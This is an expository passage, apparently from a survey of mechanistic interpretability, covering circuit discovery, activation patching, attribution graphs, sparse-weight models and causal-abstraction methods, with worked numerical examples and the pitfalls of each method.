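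To test a circuit, researchers can knock out everything else in the model. If the model still shows the behaviour, the circuit is sufficient for it. They can also knock out only the circuit, and if the behaviour then breaks down, the circuit is necessary. The whole model would pass both tests, so a circuit must also be small, with no nodes that are irrelevant to the task. Wang and colleagues add a stricter requirement, completeness, meaning that the circuit contains every node the model uses for the task.

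The choice of fixed value affects the results. Zero is the simplest, but later nodes may rely on a component's usual output as a constant, so zeroing it can do unintended damage. The main alternative is the component's average over a set of texts, which keeps whatever is the same across the set and erases whatever varies. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* lists six ways in which such experiments differ and concludes that the choice of ablation determines which task the experiment tests. Suppose a model has to complete a sentence with one of two names. If researchers set the other nodes to zero, the circuit must determine that a name comes next and choose the right one. If they use averages over sentences that all end in a name, the circuit only has to choose the right name.

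### Patching one activation

Activation patching is more selective than a knockout, because the replacement value comes from a second run on an input that differs in one respect. With the cabinet example (and invented scores), it goes like this:

1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and subtract the score for "is" from the score for "are". Say the difference is 3.
2. Run it on "The key to the cabinet", where the difference might be −2, and store the activations.
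3. Run the first phrase again, but replace one head's output at "cabinet" with its stored output from the second run. The rest of the model computes as usual.
4. Measure the difference again.

If it falls from 3 to 1, the patch accounts for 2 of the 5 points that separate the two runs, so the head's output carries a good deal of the information about whether the subject is plural. Researchers repeat this for every head and position, and average over many pairs of sentences. They can also patch from the "keys" run into the "key" run to test whether one head's output is enough to make the model predict "are" again.

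The patched output might affect the verb directly or through later heads, and this procedure doesn't distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which changes a head's output only along the direct route to a chosen receiver, such as another head's query. They worked backwards, starting with the heads that write directly to the output scores and then looking for the heads that influence those heads.

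### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known result of this method concerns prompts like "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". A simple procedure for this is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues traced this procedure to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they grouped into seven classes. Some heads detect that the second "John" is a repeat. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the "name mover" heads away from "John", so that they attend to "Mary" and copy it. The circuit did much better than a simpler one but failed the hardest tests. It also leaves out the MLPs, although the model can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are knocked out. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) argues that a head does too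 many jobs to be interpreted, and builds circuits from dictionary latents instead. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses sparse latents to study the model's mistakes, and reports that GPT-2 small is 79.7% accurate on the paper's version of the task.

### When other parts compensate

When Wang and colleagues knocked out the main name movers, other heads that don't normally copy the name to the output began to do so. The researchers called these heads backup name movers. Self-repair is the name for the general phenomenon.

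Self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret. Suppose a name mover adds 2 to the correct name's lead, and a backup head adds 1.5 once the name mover is removed. The measured effect of removing the name mover is only 0.5, so it looks unimportant. The backup head contributes a lot in the damaged model, though it does little in the intact one.

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem earlier. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region stopped the birds from singing properly, but when the region was permanently destroyed, they recovered their song after a while. The sudden silencing had disrupted regions downstream, so its immediate effect on singing didn't show that the silenced region produces the song.

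Hu and colleagues use such cases to separate three claims. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. The organisation is how the components' roles depend on one another. If ablating a head lowers the score for "Mary", the head is causally relevant, but its role could be to copy the name, block "John" or supply a constant that later layers depend on.

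In the indirect-object study, Wang and colleagues tested the heads' relevance, role and organisation separately. Path patching to the output showed that the name movers were relevant. To establish their role, the researchers calculated what each name mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. To find out how the heads were organised, they patched only the route from earlier heads to the name movers' queries and found four heads that direct the name movers' attention.

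Finding out how parts work together can require intervening on more than one at a time. In a mouse experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, activity that prepares a movement recovered quickly after researchers briefly silenced one side of a brain region, but did not recover in time when they silenced both sides. Either side could maintain the activity and restore it in the other. If the researchers had only silenced one side, it would have seemed unimportant. Removing a model's attention heads one at a time can mislead in the same way when two heads can compensate for each other's loss.

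### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a circuit diagram for one prompt, with dictionary latents as its main nodes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It uses transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input using a few active latents. The transcoder replaces the MLP's nonlinear step, which would otherwise make it hard to calculate how one latent influences another. In the paper's cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

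Replacing all of a model's MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, and the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original's prediction was correct but less than 80% confident, to exclude uninteresting cases. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports a similar 59% for its own transcoder.

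A replacement that is wrong half the time can't explain much, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output, which appears in the graph as an error node that influences other nodes but is itself unexplained. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the real run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original output by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

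With those parts frozen, each latent's input is a simple sum. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A = a × w

where a is the source's activation and w is the strength of the connection on this prompt. Suppose a "Texas" latent has a value of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" latent, a "say a capital" latent has a value of 3 and a connection of 0.4, and an error node contributes −0.2. The input to "say Austin" is then 2 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 3. If that is above its threshold, the latent is active, and the edges show how much each source contributed.

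Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. It typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the explanation. Researchers then group similar latents by hand into "supernodes", such as several latents that all respond to "Digital" in different contexts. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70. This means that roughly 70% of the important nodes' input came from nodes still in the graph, rather than from errors or pruned nodes. Raising the score to 0.87 took 236 nodes, so a graph's completeness depends partly on how many nodes a reader can follow.

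### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. One is a direct link between Dallas and Austin. In the other, the model works out that the state is Texas and then recalls its capital. "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents, "capital" latents activate "say a capital" latents, and the "Texas" and "say a capital" latents both lead to "say Austin".

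The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" latents, the "Texas" latents became weaker while the "say a capital" latents hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" latents, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

The researchers then took the latents that were active for California in a prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the "Texas" latents in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap produced the specific answer that the two-step account predicts, so it is better evidence for an intermediate step than suppression alone, which could change the answer just by disrupting the model's computation. Some swaps with places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention, so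 those latents may not fit the same circuit as well.

Some of the agreement in such tests is automatic, however, because the method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that certain effects before that layer match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers. Ameisen and colleagues also checked the method more broadly and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one latent's influence on another in the graph and the effect on the second latent of removing the first. When they made the same change in the corrected replacement and in the real model, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged more and more over the following layers, so a long chain in a graph is less trustworthy than a short one.

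### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and say that even in those examples they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One large omission is how attention patterns form. The graphs show what information moves between positions, but not why it moves, because they treat the attention patterns as fixed. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that attention picked out that word because "Aunt" came before it. This missing step is the interesting part, and researchers already understood it in simpler models. Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice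 question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer to the token "B" without showing how the model picked out 1945.

Error nodes can also hide the explanation. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes for that text were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what made the model refuse. Graphs of active latents also leave out inactive ones, which can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" latents that other latents suppress when a question mentions a familiar person. If the model makes up an answer, part of the reason may be that the "can't answer" latents stayed off, and the graph wouldn't show them.

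### Later versions

Anthropic addressed the first omission within months. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain attention patterns by the interactions between latents at the query and key positions, and add these interactions to the graphs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues say in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that this still doesn't usually produce a simple attention circuit, because the computation is spread over many heads. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, presented in 2026, uses no replacement model. Its method, ACC++, searches a single forward pass for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another.

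To reduce the labour, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model sort latents into supernodes, and tests this on 15 reference graphs for one model. The procedure ignores each latent's layer and token, and how the latents influence one another, so it groups them by what they seem to mean rather than by what they do in the circuit. The grouping also works on neurons, which Arora and colleagues had already used to build circuits.

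Researchers have also applied the method to other kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes both images and text. Human experts still have to derive the final circuit. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) graphs only the difference between a reasoning model and its base model, which leaves much less to explain.

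*DifFRACT* (2026) compares two ways of choosing latents in image generators: from a graph of their connections, or because they are active together. One test was to make a generator give an object a colour other than its usual one. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, intervening on the latents from the graph worked more often and ruined fewer images, but it still destroyed the object about a third of the time. Knowing the connections therefore helped, but it didn't make the intervention reliable.

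### One prompt is not a general mechanism

The Dallas graph explains the model's answer to one prompt. It doesn't show that the model finds every state capital this way, or even that it would use the same latents for a differently worded question about Dallas. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no "say 'during'" latent that was active on all of them. Each latent covered only some of the prompts, and latents in larger transcoders tended to be even narrower. Two graphs may therefore have no nodes in common even when the model uses the same general mechanism for both prompts, and someone has to judge whether their supernodes correspond.

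Connections that are the same for every prompt are the obvious place to look for general mechanisms, but a strong one doesn't always mean that two latents interact. The direct connection between two latents is a fixed number, the dot product of what the first writes to the residual stream and what the second reads from it. Because millions of latents share the stream, nearly all of them overlap a little, and two that are never active together can have a strong connection. Anthropic calls such connections interference weights.

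*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 follow-up, measures the problem in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. Describing the model as direct connections between tokens, positions, latents and outputs takes about 331 million connections. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output favours "utions", although "INutions" never occurs in the training text. This connection only ever makes the model's predictions worse, but other connections normally outweigh it.

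Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million connections is still about 50 million, or 17 times the number of parameters in the model, so a complete list of them would be longer than the list of weights it was supposed to explain.

General mechanisms are easier to find in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the latents that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections among these latents made sense. One set of latents handles the last digits, another handles the approximate size of the answer, and the model combines their outputs. The mechanism is general only within small sums, and the researchers could find it because they could list every possible input.

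### Models trained to have small circuits

Another option is to train models whose circuits are easier to find. In work OpenAI released in November 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

They chose 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and found a circuit for each task by removing as many nodes as they could while keeping the loss below a set limit. A node is a small unit, such as one neuron or one entry that an attention head reads, and removing it means fixing it at its average value. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary (dense) models that predict code equally well.

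The clearest circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Ablating these few nodes severely damages the behaviour, which stays nearly intact when everything else is ablated.

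A second circuit led to predictions about the whole model. This circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. If this description is right, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a simple list twice, and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes it only once. Both happened, and the second happened even in the unpruned model. These successful predictions are better evidence for the description than a low loss on the task, because nobody used those inputs to find the circuit.

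The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense models. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers have had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a shorter account of the project, says that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted.

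Sparse models might be useful as translations of ordinary, dense models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that convert activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second edit worked less well.

### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

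A 2026 post, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeats the main comparison on small models trained on simple stories and mostly confirms the result. It then examines whether the pruned circuits are what the full models use.

One test applied the pruning to a nonsense task, which was to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A circuit for the sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he", needed about ten. The pruning had evidently created a behaviour that the full model didn't have. In other circuits, a node that responded to male names in the full model responded to female names after pruning.

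The circuits could also generalise differently from the model. In prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. The pruning used only prompts whose two names had different genders, so a circuit could follow the first name or take a shortcut and choose the pronoun that didn't match the second. The full model was right on 81% of prompts where both names had the same gender, so it wasn't relying on the shortcut, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that relied on it.

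One possible reason, suggested in a comment under the post, is that someone who can choose which of many nodes to remove can pick a set whose effects happen to cancel out. Bushnaq and colleagues met this problem with "The princess lost", and the commenter recommends their remedy, which is to let an adversary switch the removed nodes back on.

These results cast doubt on the pruning but not on sparse training. The pruning they tested also set nodes to zero. Gao and colleagues set them to their average values instead, which the post's author thinks may give more faithful circuits. The successful bracket predictions suggest that OpenAI's circuits capture something real about how the model works. But a circuit that is sufficient, small and easy to read may still not be the one the model uses.

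### Do circuits come first?

In the network that squares a number, most of the variation in the activations was a by-product of how the network built a curve from straight pieces. One might conclude that features in general are by-products of circuits.

A circuit description can help explain why a model has the latents it does. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one of the active latents responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. Ameisen and colleagues trace the need for such latents to the way a latent adds up its inputs and applies a threshold. Suppose a latent receives one input from each number. Its total for 1 + 4 plus its total for 2 + 3 must equal its total for 1 + 3 plus its total for 2 + 4, because the same four inputs are involved. So a latent that is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and can't stand for "the sum is 5". The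 network therefore has to detect particular pairs of digits first and combine them afterwards, a step that addition itself doesn't require. The researchers had mistaken the 6-and-9 latent for "the sum ends in 5" when they looked only at text examples.

Other results also suggest that connections shape features. Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser also made the residual stream activations sparser, although their training didn't directly require this. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that a latent's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that the features a model uses need not form a dictionary for its activations, in which case rebuilding the activations would be the wrong way to look for them.

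Some features, though, exist before any circuit has acted. The lookup table puts each token's identity into the residual stream before the first head or neuron acts. The latents with good labels in untrained networks are an even clearer case, because those networks have no learned circuits that could have produced them.

Researchers also usually can't find circuits before they find features. An attribution graph is built from latents that have already been identified, and is only as readable as they are. Connections alone are a poor guide, as "INutions" shows, because a connection means little until you know when the things it joins are active together. The claim that circuits come first is therefore most convincing for features in the middle of a computation and as an explanation of why they exist, and much less useful as advice about where to start looking.

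The components of a circuit may not be fundamental either. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same during training and across model sizes, while the attention heads that carried it out changed.

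## When is an algorithm or logical formula a true description of a network?

If a network's algorithm can stay the same while the heads that carry it out change, it may be better to describe the algorithm than the heads. But an algorithm is harder to check, because different algorithms can give identical outputs. A researcher who proposes one has to show that the network goes through its steps. The usual standard is causal abstraction, a formal relation in which corresponding interventions on the algorithm and the network have corresponding effects.

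### Two ways to add three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a network that takes three numbers from 0 to 9, called x, y and z, and outputs their sum. Under hypothesis A, the network first computes x + y and then adds z. Under hypothesis B, it first computes y + z and then adds x. Both procedures give the right answer for every input, so we can't tell from the outputs which one the network uses.

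An interchange intervention can. It runs a procedure on one input, the base, but replaces an intermediate value with the one from another input, the source. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 7) as the source, the two hypotheses make different predictions:

| Hypothesis | Intermediate value from the source | Number left from the base | Predicted output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 + 5 = 9 | z = 3 | 12 |
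| B | 5 + 7 = 12 | x = 1 | 13 |

The researcher then does the same to the network by activation patching. They choose a location that might hold the intermediate value, such as a group of neurons, and copy its activations from the source run into the base run. An output of 12 supports A, and 13 supports B. If the output stays at 6, the swap had no effect. If it changes to 16, the source's total, the location probably carries all three numbers.

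The two hypotheses predict different outputs only when x and z change by different amounts between base and source. Geiger and colleagues' illustration uses the source (4, 5, 6), which works for explaining the method but would not separate the hypotheses, since A predicts 9 + 3 and B predicts 11 + 1. One intervention can rule out a hypothesis but can't establish one. With (4, 5, 7), an output of 13 would rule out A, but it would fit both B and a network that starts with x + z, because 11 + 2 is also 13.

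To establish A, Geiger and colleagues require the network to match the prediction for every pair of base and source inputs. With 1,000 possible inputs, there are a million ordered pairs. A second location must pass the same test for z. Unlike probing, which shows only whether a value can be read, these tests show whether the network uses it.

### Interchange accuracy

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm on every pair, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that is right on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs but has an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. The algorithm has two intermediate variables. Each can be tested on 16 ordered pairs of inputs, and the network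 disagrees with the algorithm on six of the resulting 32 interventions.

Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to language. Given two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", their models had to decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The candidate algorithm compared the two sentences phrase by phrase and combined the results in a tree. A model based on BERT, an early transformer, got about 88% of new examples right and partly matched the algorithm under intervention. An older kind of network got 46% right and showed no such match.

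### Learning where to look

An intermediate value may be spread over many neurons that also carry other things, and swapping whole neurons would then swap too much. Distributed alignment search (DAS) deals with this by learning an alignment map: a reversible function that turns an activation vector into a new list of the same length, in which a few chosen entries should hold the algorithm's variable. The intervention has three steps:

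1. Apply the map to the base activation and to the source activation.
2. Replace the chosen entries in the base's list with the source's.
3. Reverse the map and let the network finish its computation.

In the standard version, the map is a rotation. If the variable occupies a single direction d of length 1, the new activation is

h_new = h_base + (d · h_source − d · h_base) d

Training adjusts the map until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions, and researchers then measure interchange accuracy on pairs that they held back.

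DAS can only test an algorithm that someone has already thought of. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore, 2026) loosens this requirement. The researcher still has to declare how a swap should change the answer, but the method takes the expected answers from the model itself instead of from a separately written algorithm. It did about as well as supervised alignment on a standard benchmark.

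### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition provided the best-known early case of an algorithm recovered from a trained network. In modular addition, numbers wrap around, as hours do: on a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 = 3. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113. It placed each number on several circles and added two numbers by combining their angles, using identities from trigonometry such as

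cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks could learn a different algorithm, which they named the pizza, calling Nanda's version the clock. A pizza network averages the two points. The midpoint between 8 and 7 o'clock lies towards half past seven, and the midpoint between 1 and 2 lies exactly opposite, towards half past one. Every pair of hours that adds up to 3 on a clock has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum. Small changes to the architecture, such as how freely attention could vary, affected which algorithm a network learned.

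Clock and pizza networks give the same answers but with different confidence. When two numbers lie nearly opposite each other on a circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, and its direction is a poor guide to the sum. This lowers a pizza network's confidence for such pairs on any one circle, but not a clock network's. Williams and colleagues cite this work for the idea that one task can have many solutions, so a model's success at a task doesn't show how the model does it.

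The shape of a network's activations also doesn't establish which algorithm it uses. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, even though language models arrange the months in a circle, which might suggest that they do calendar sums by rotation.

### Reading logic from weights

We can describe some small networks as logical formulas. Suppose x and y are each 0 or 1, and a neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1). It outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it computes "x and y". We can work this out from its two weights and its bias, without running the network.

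Recovering logical formulas from a network is harder when many of them share the same neurons. In 2025, Micah Adler, Dan Alistarh and Nir Shavit proposed separating them by the signs of the weights. In the small networks they trained on logical functions, inputs that belong to the same "and" tend to have positive weights into the same set of neurons. These sets overlap, so each neuron helps compute several formulas and looks polysemantic, but the pattern across neurons still identifies the formulas. They can read the formulas from the weights alone, partly because they already know what each input stands for. So far the method has worked only on small networks and simple logic.

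### 45,543 readings of one circuit diagram

More than one formula may describe a network, even a tiny one with known inputs. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network can compute it as "x or y, but not both", or as "x without y, or y without x". Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, and asked which formula it used. The network was small enough for them to list every subnetwork.

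They first looked for circuits and found that, of all the subnetworks, 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates so that every neuron's gate followed correctly from those of the neurons feeding it. They found about 536 ways per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

They then worked in the other direction, from formulas to neurons. They tested two of the 56 formulas for XOR that would fit in the network. Both matched the network with an interchange accuracy of 100%, in a combined total of 159 different places.

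As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with formulas. No network had just one circuit reading, and preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one.

Part of the problem is that two binary inputs have only four combinations, so a wrong formula has few chances to fail. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on up to four logic gates at once. The circuit counts also come from a weak test, which ran each circuit with everything else deleted, much like the test of the six subcomponents that produced "her" after "The princess lost". The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed intervention tests on the whole network.

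More realistic data didn't remove the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone that each reproduced those layers' output perfectly. They accept that large language models might behave differently, but think anyone who expects this should explain why.

### When the map does the work

Alignment maps can also lead researchers to find algorithms that aren't there. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof mainly assumes that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some activation that would produce it.

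The addition example shows why. Suppose the network computes y + z first, but someone wants to show that it computes x + y. They choose a map that puts x + y in one part of the list and everything else about the input in the rest. After a swap, the list contains the source's x + y and the base's other information. There may be no real input that produces this combination, in which case the map can send it back to any activation, including one that makes the network answer 12. The interchange accuracy is perfect because the map computes the answer and encodes it in the activation it gives the network.

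Maps like this can be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the indirect-object task, in which a model chooses between two names. Their candidate algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, even Pythia models with random weights that couldn't do the task reached nearly 100% interchange accuracy. With a linear map, the 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect match only after it had finished training.

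This seems like a good reason to allow only linear maps, though that rule would miss variables that a network encodes in a curved or tangled way. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to think the variable is encoded linearly. Probing had the same problem, since a powerful enough probe can learn a property itself rather than read it from the network, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

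They also found that the flexible map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a map learned from some examples will work on others, so testing on new kinds of input can catch at least some false matches.

### The subspace illusion

Linear maps can mislead too, even when they consist of a single direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units. It takes in a number x, sets the units to (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third:

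output = 2 · h₂ + h₃ = x

Only the third unit carries the signal from x to the output. The first varies with x but connects to nothing, and the second could change the output but is always zero.

Next, we patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, (0.71, 0.71, 0), with a base input of 3 and a source input of 5. The base activation is (3, 0, 3) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5). The formula for swapping one direction gives (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 + 3 = 5. This is the output the network would give for an input of 5, although the patch did not change the third unit, which carries the input to the output. The patch activated the second unit because the first unit's value differed between the base and the source.

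Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". They used DAS to find a direction in the neurons of one MLP layer that seemed to encode which name came first. Patching it removed 46.7% of the correct name's lead, but patching the entire layer increased the lead by 8%. At least three-quarters of the dimensions in that layer's neuron space have no effect on the layer's output, so many directions there are like the first unit. When the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, its effect fell to 13.5%. The same check on a direction they found in the residual stream reduced its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (A figure over 100% means that the other name took the lead.) They concluded that the residual stream direction was real.

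Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who work on DAS, replied that using such dimensions is not wrong in itself, and that people can still use the direction to predict and change what the model does. Makelov and colleagues' own example partly supports this reply. If you rotate the coordinates of the three units, the illusory direction and the third unit exchange roles, so the arithmetic alone doesn't determine which is the real one. Makelov and colleagues answered that a real transformer isn't so symmetrical, because a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream. Their point seems right for explaining how a model works, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to change the model's answer.

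### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a way to measure the problem without deciding who is right. Copying a whole activation vector from one run to another involves no training, so its effect must come from the network. They prove that if you split the vector into parts at right angles, the parts' effects add up approximately to the effect of the whole. In the network with three units, the sum is exact:

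| Direction patched | Change in the output |
| --- | --- |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0), the illusory direction | +2 |
| (0.71, −0.71, 0) | −2 |
| (0, 0, 1), the third unit | +2 |
| Whole activation | +2 |

The illusory direction has an effect only because the patch leaves out its partner direction, which would have cancelled that effect. Patching a part can therefore change the output more than patching the whole whenever the rest has the opposite effect. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz's formula, patching the strongest single direction in this network would raise the output by about 4.2, to 7.2, which is higher than the source value of 5.

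DAS usually trains with an objective that rewards larger effects without limit, so it tends to find directions whose effects exceed that of copying the whole activation. On one benchmark, its scores were typically two to three times as high. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of copying the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. Earlier researchers had taken the high scores as a sign that DAS isolates a variable especially well. The comparison also casts slight doubt on the direction that Makelov and colleagues trusted, because its effect was 140.7%, compared with 123.6% when they copied the whole residual stream. The direction may be real, but its strength may come partly from the training.

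Copying the activation at one location would understate what a network does if the network produces an effect only through several locations together.

### A verb that agrees with gender

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure that links two unrelated properties, the subject's gender and the verb's number. A competent model matches the verb to a singular or plural subject, so it should not write "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter". An algorithm in which the subject's gender sets the verb's number is false of both English and the model.

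Yet DAS can seem to confirm it. Suppose the model had an extra neuron that recorded the subject's gender and had no outgoing connections. A direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number would pick up the difference between "man" and "woman" and turn it into a change of verb. Real models usually already have a direction that separates the genders, so the extra neuron isn't necessary. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. Using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, they found such features in language models, in agreement tasks like this one and in two-digit addition.

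The model normally uses the direction that controls the verb, unlike the always-zero unit in Makelov and colleagues' network, but the supposed link between that direction and gender is false. Comparing the effect of copying the direction with the effect of copying the whole state should help here. If you copied the entire state from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence, the model would still write "is", since both subjects are singular. It writes "are" only when you copy just the learned direction.

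### Choosing interventions that could fail

The source (4, 5, 7) separated the two ways of adding, but (4, 5, 6) did not. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for choosing interventions that separate candidate explanations. It starts with a set of candidates, finds and runs an intervention on which they disagree, and discards those that predicted the wrong result. It repeats this until no allowed intervention could separate the remaining candidates.

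The researchers tested the procedure on image classifiers trained on pictures of three handwritten digits. The colour of the ink varied with the size of the number, so a classifier could use a digit's shape or just its colour. Ordinary classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind, but when the researchers edited single digits, the classifiers' answers disagreed with the digits' shapes 26% of the time. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per picture to determine what a classifier was responding to.

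The procedure's guarantee holds only if the right explanation is among the candidates. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the procedure could certify a false explanation. Khanzadeh and colleagues found that twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of these false certificates, so it is worth trying some interventions that no candidate suggested.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general problem with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. You can't tell which one by looking at them or weighing them, but you can with a magnet. Similarly, experiments on a network narrow the explanations down to an equivalence class, the set of all explanations that predict the same results for those experiments. A researcher can claim to have found the class, but needs a new kind of experiment to choose among its members.

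### Is there one right explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think that a network does have one right explanation, given by its internal steps. They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer, over a stated range of inputs. Both ways of adding three numbers are behaviourally faithful to a network that adds correctly, but at most one is explanatorily faithful if the network has a single intermediate sum.

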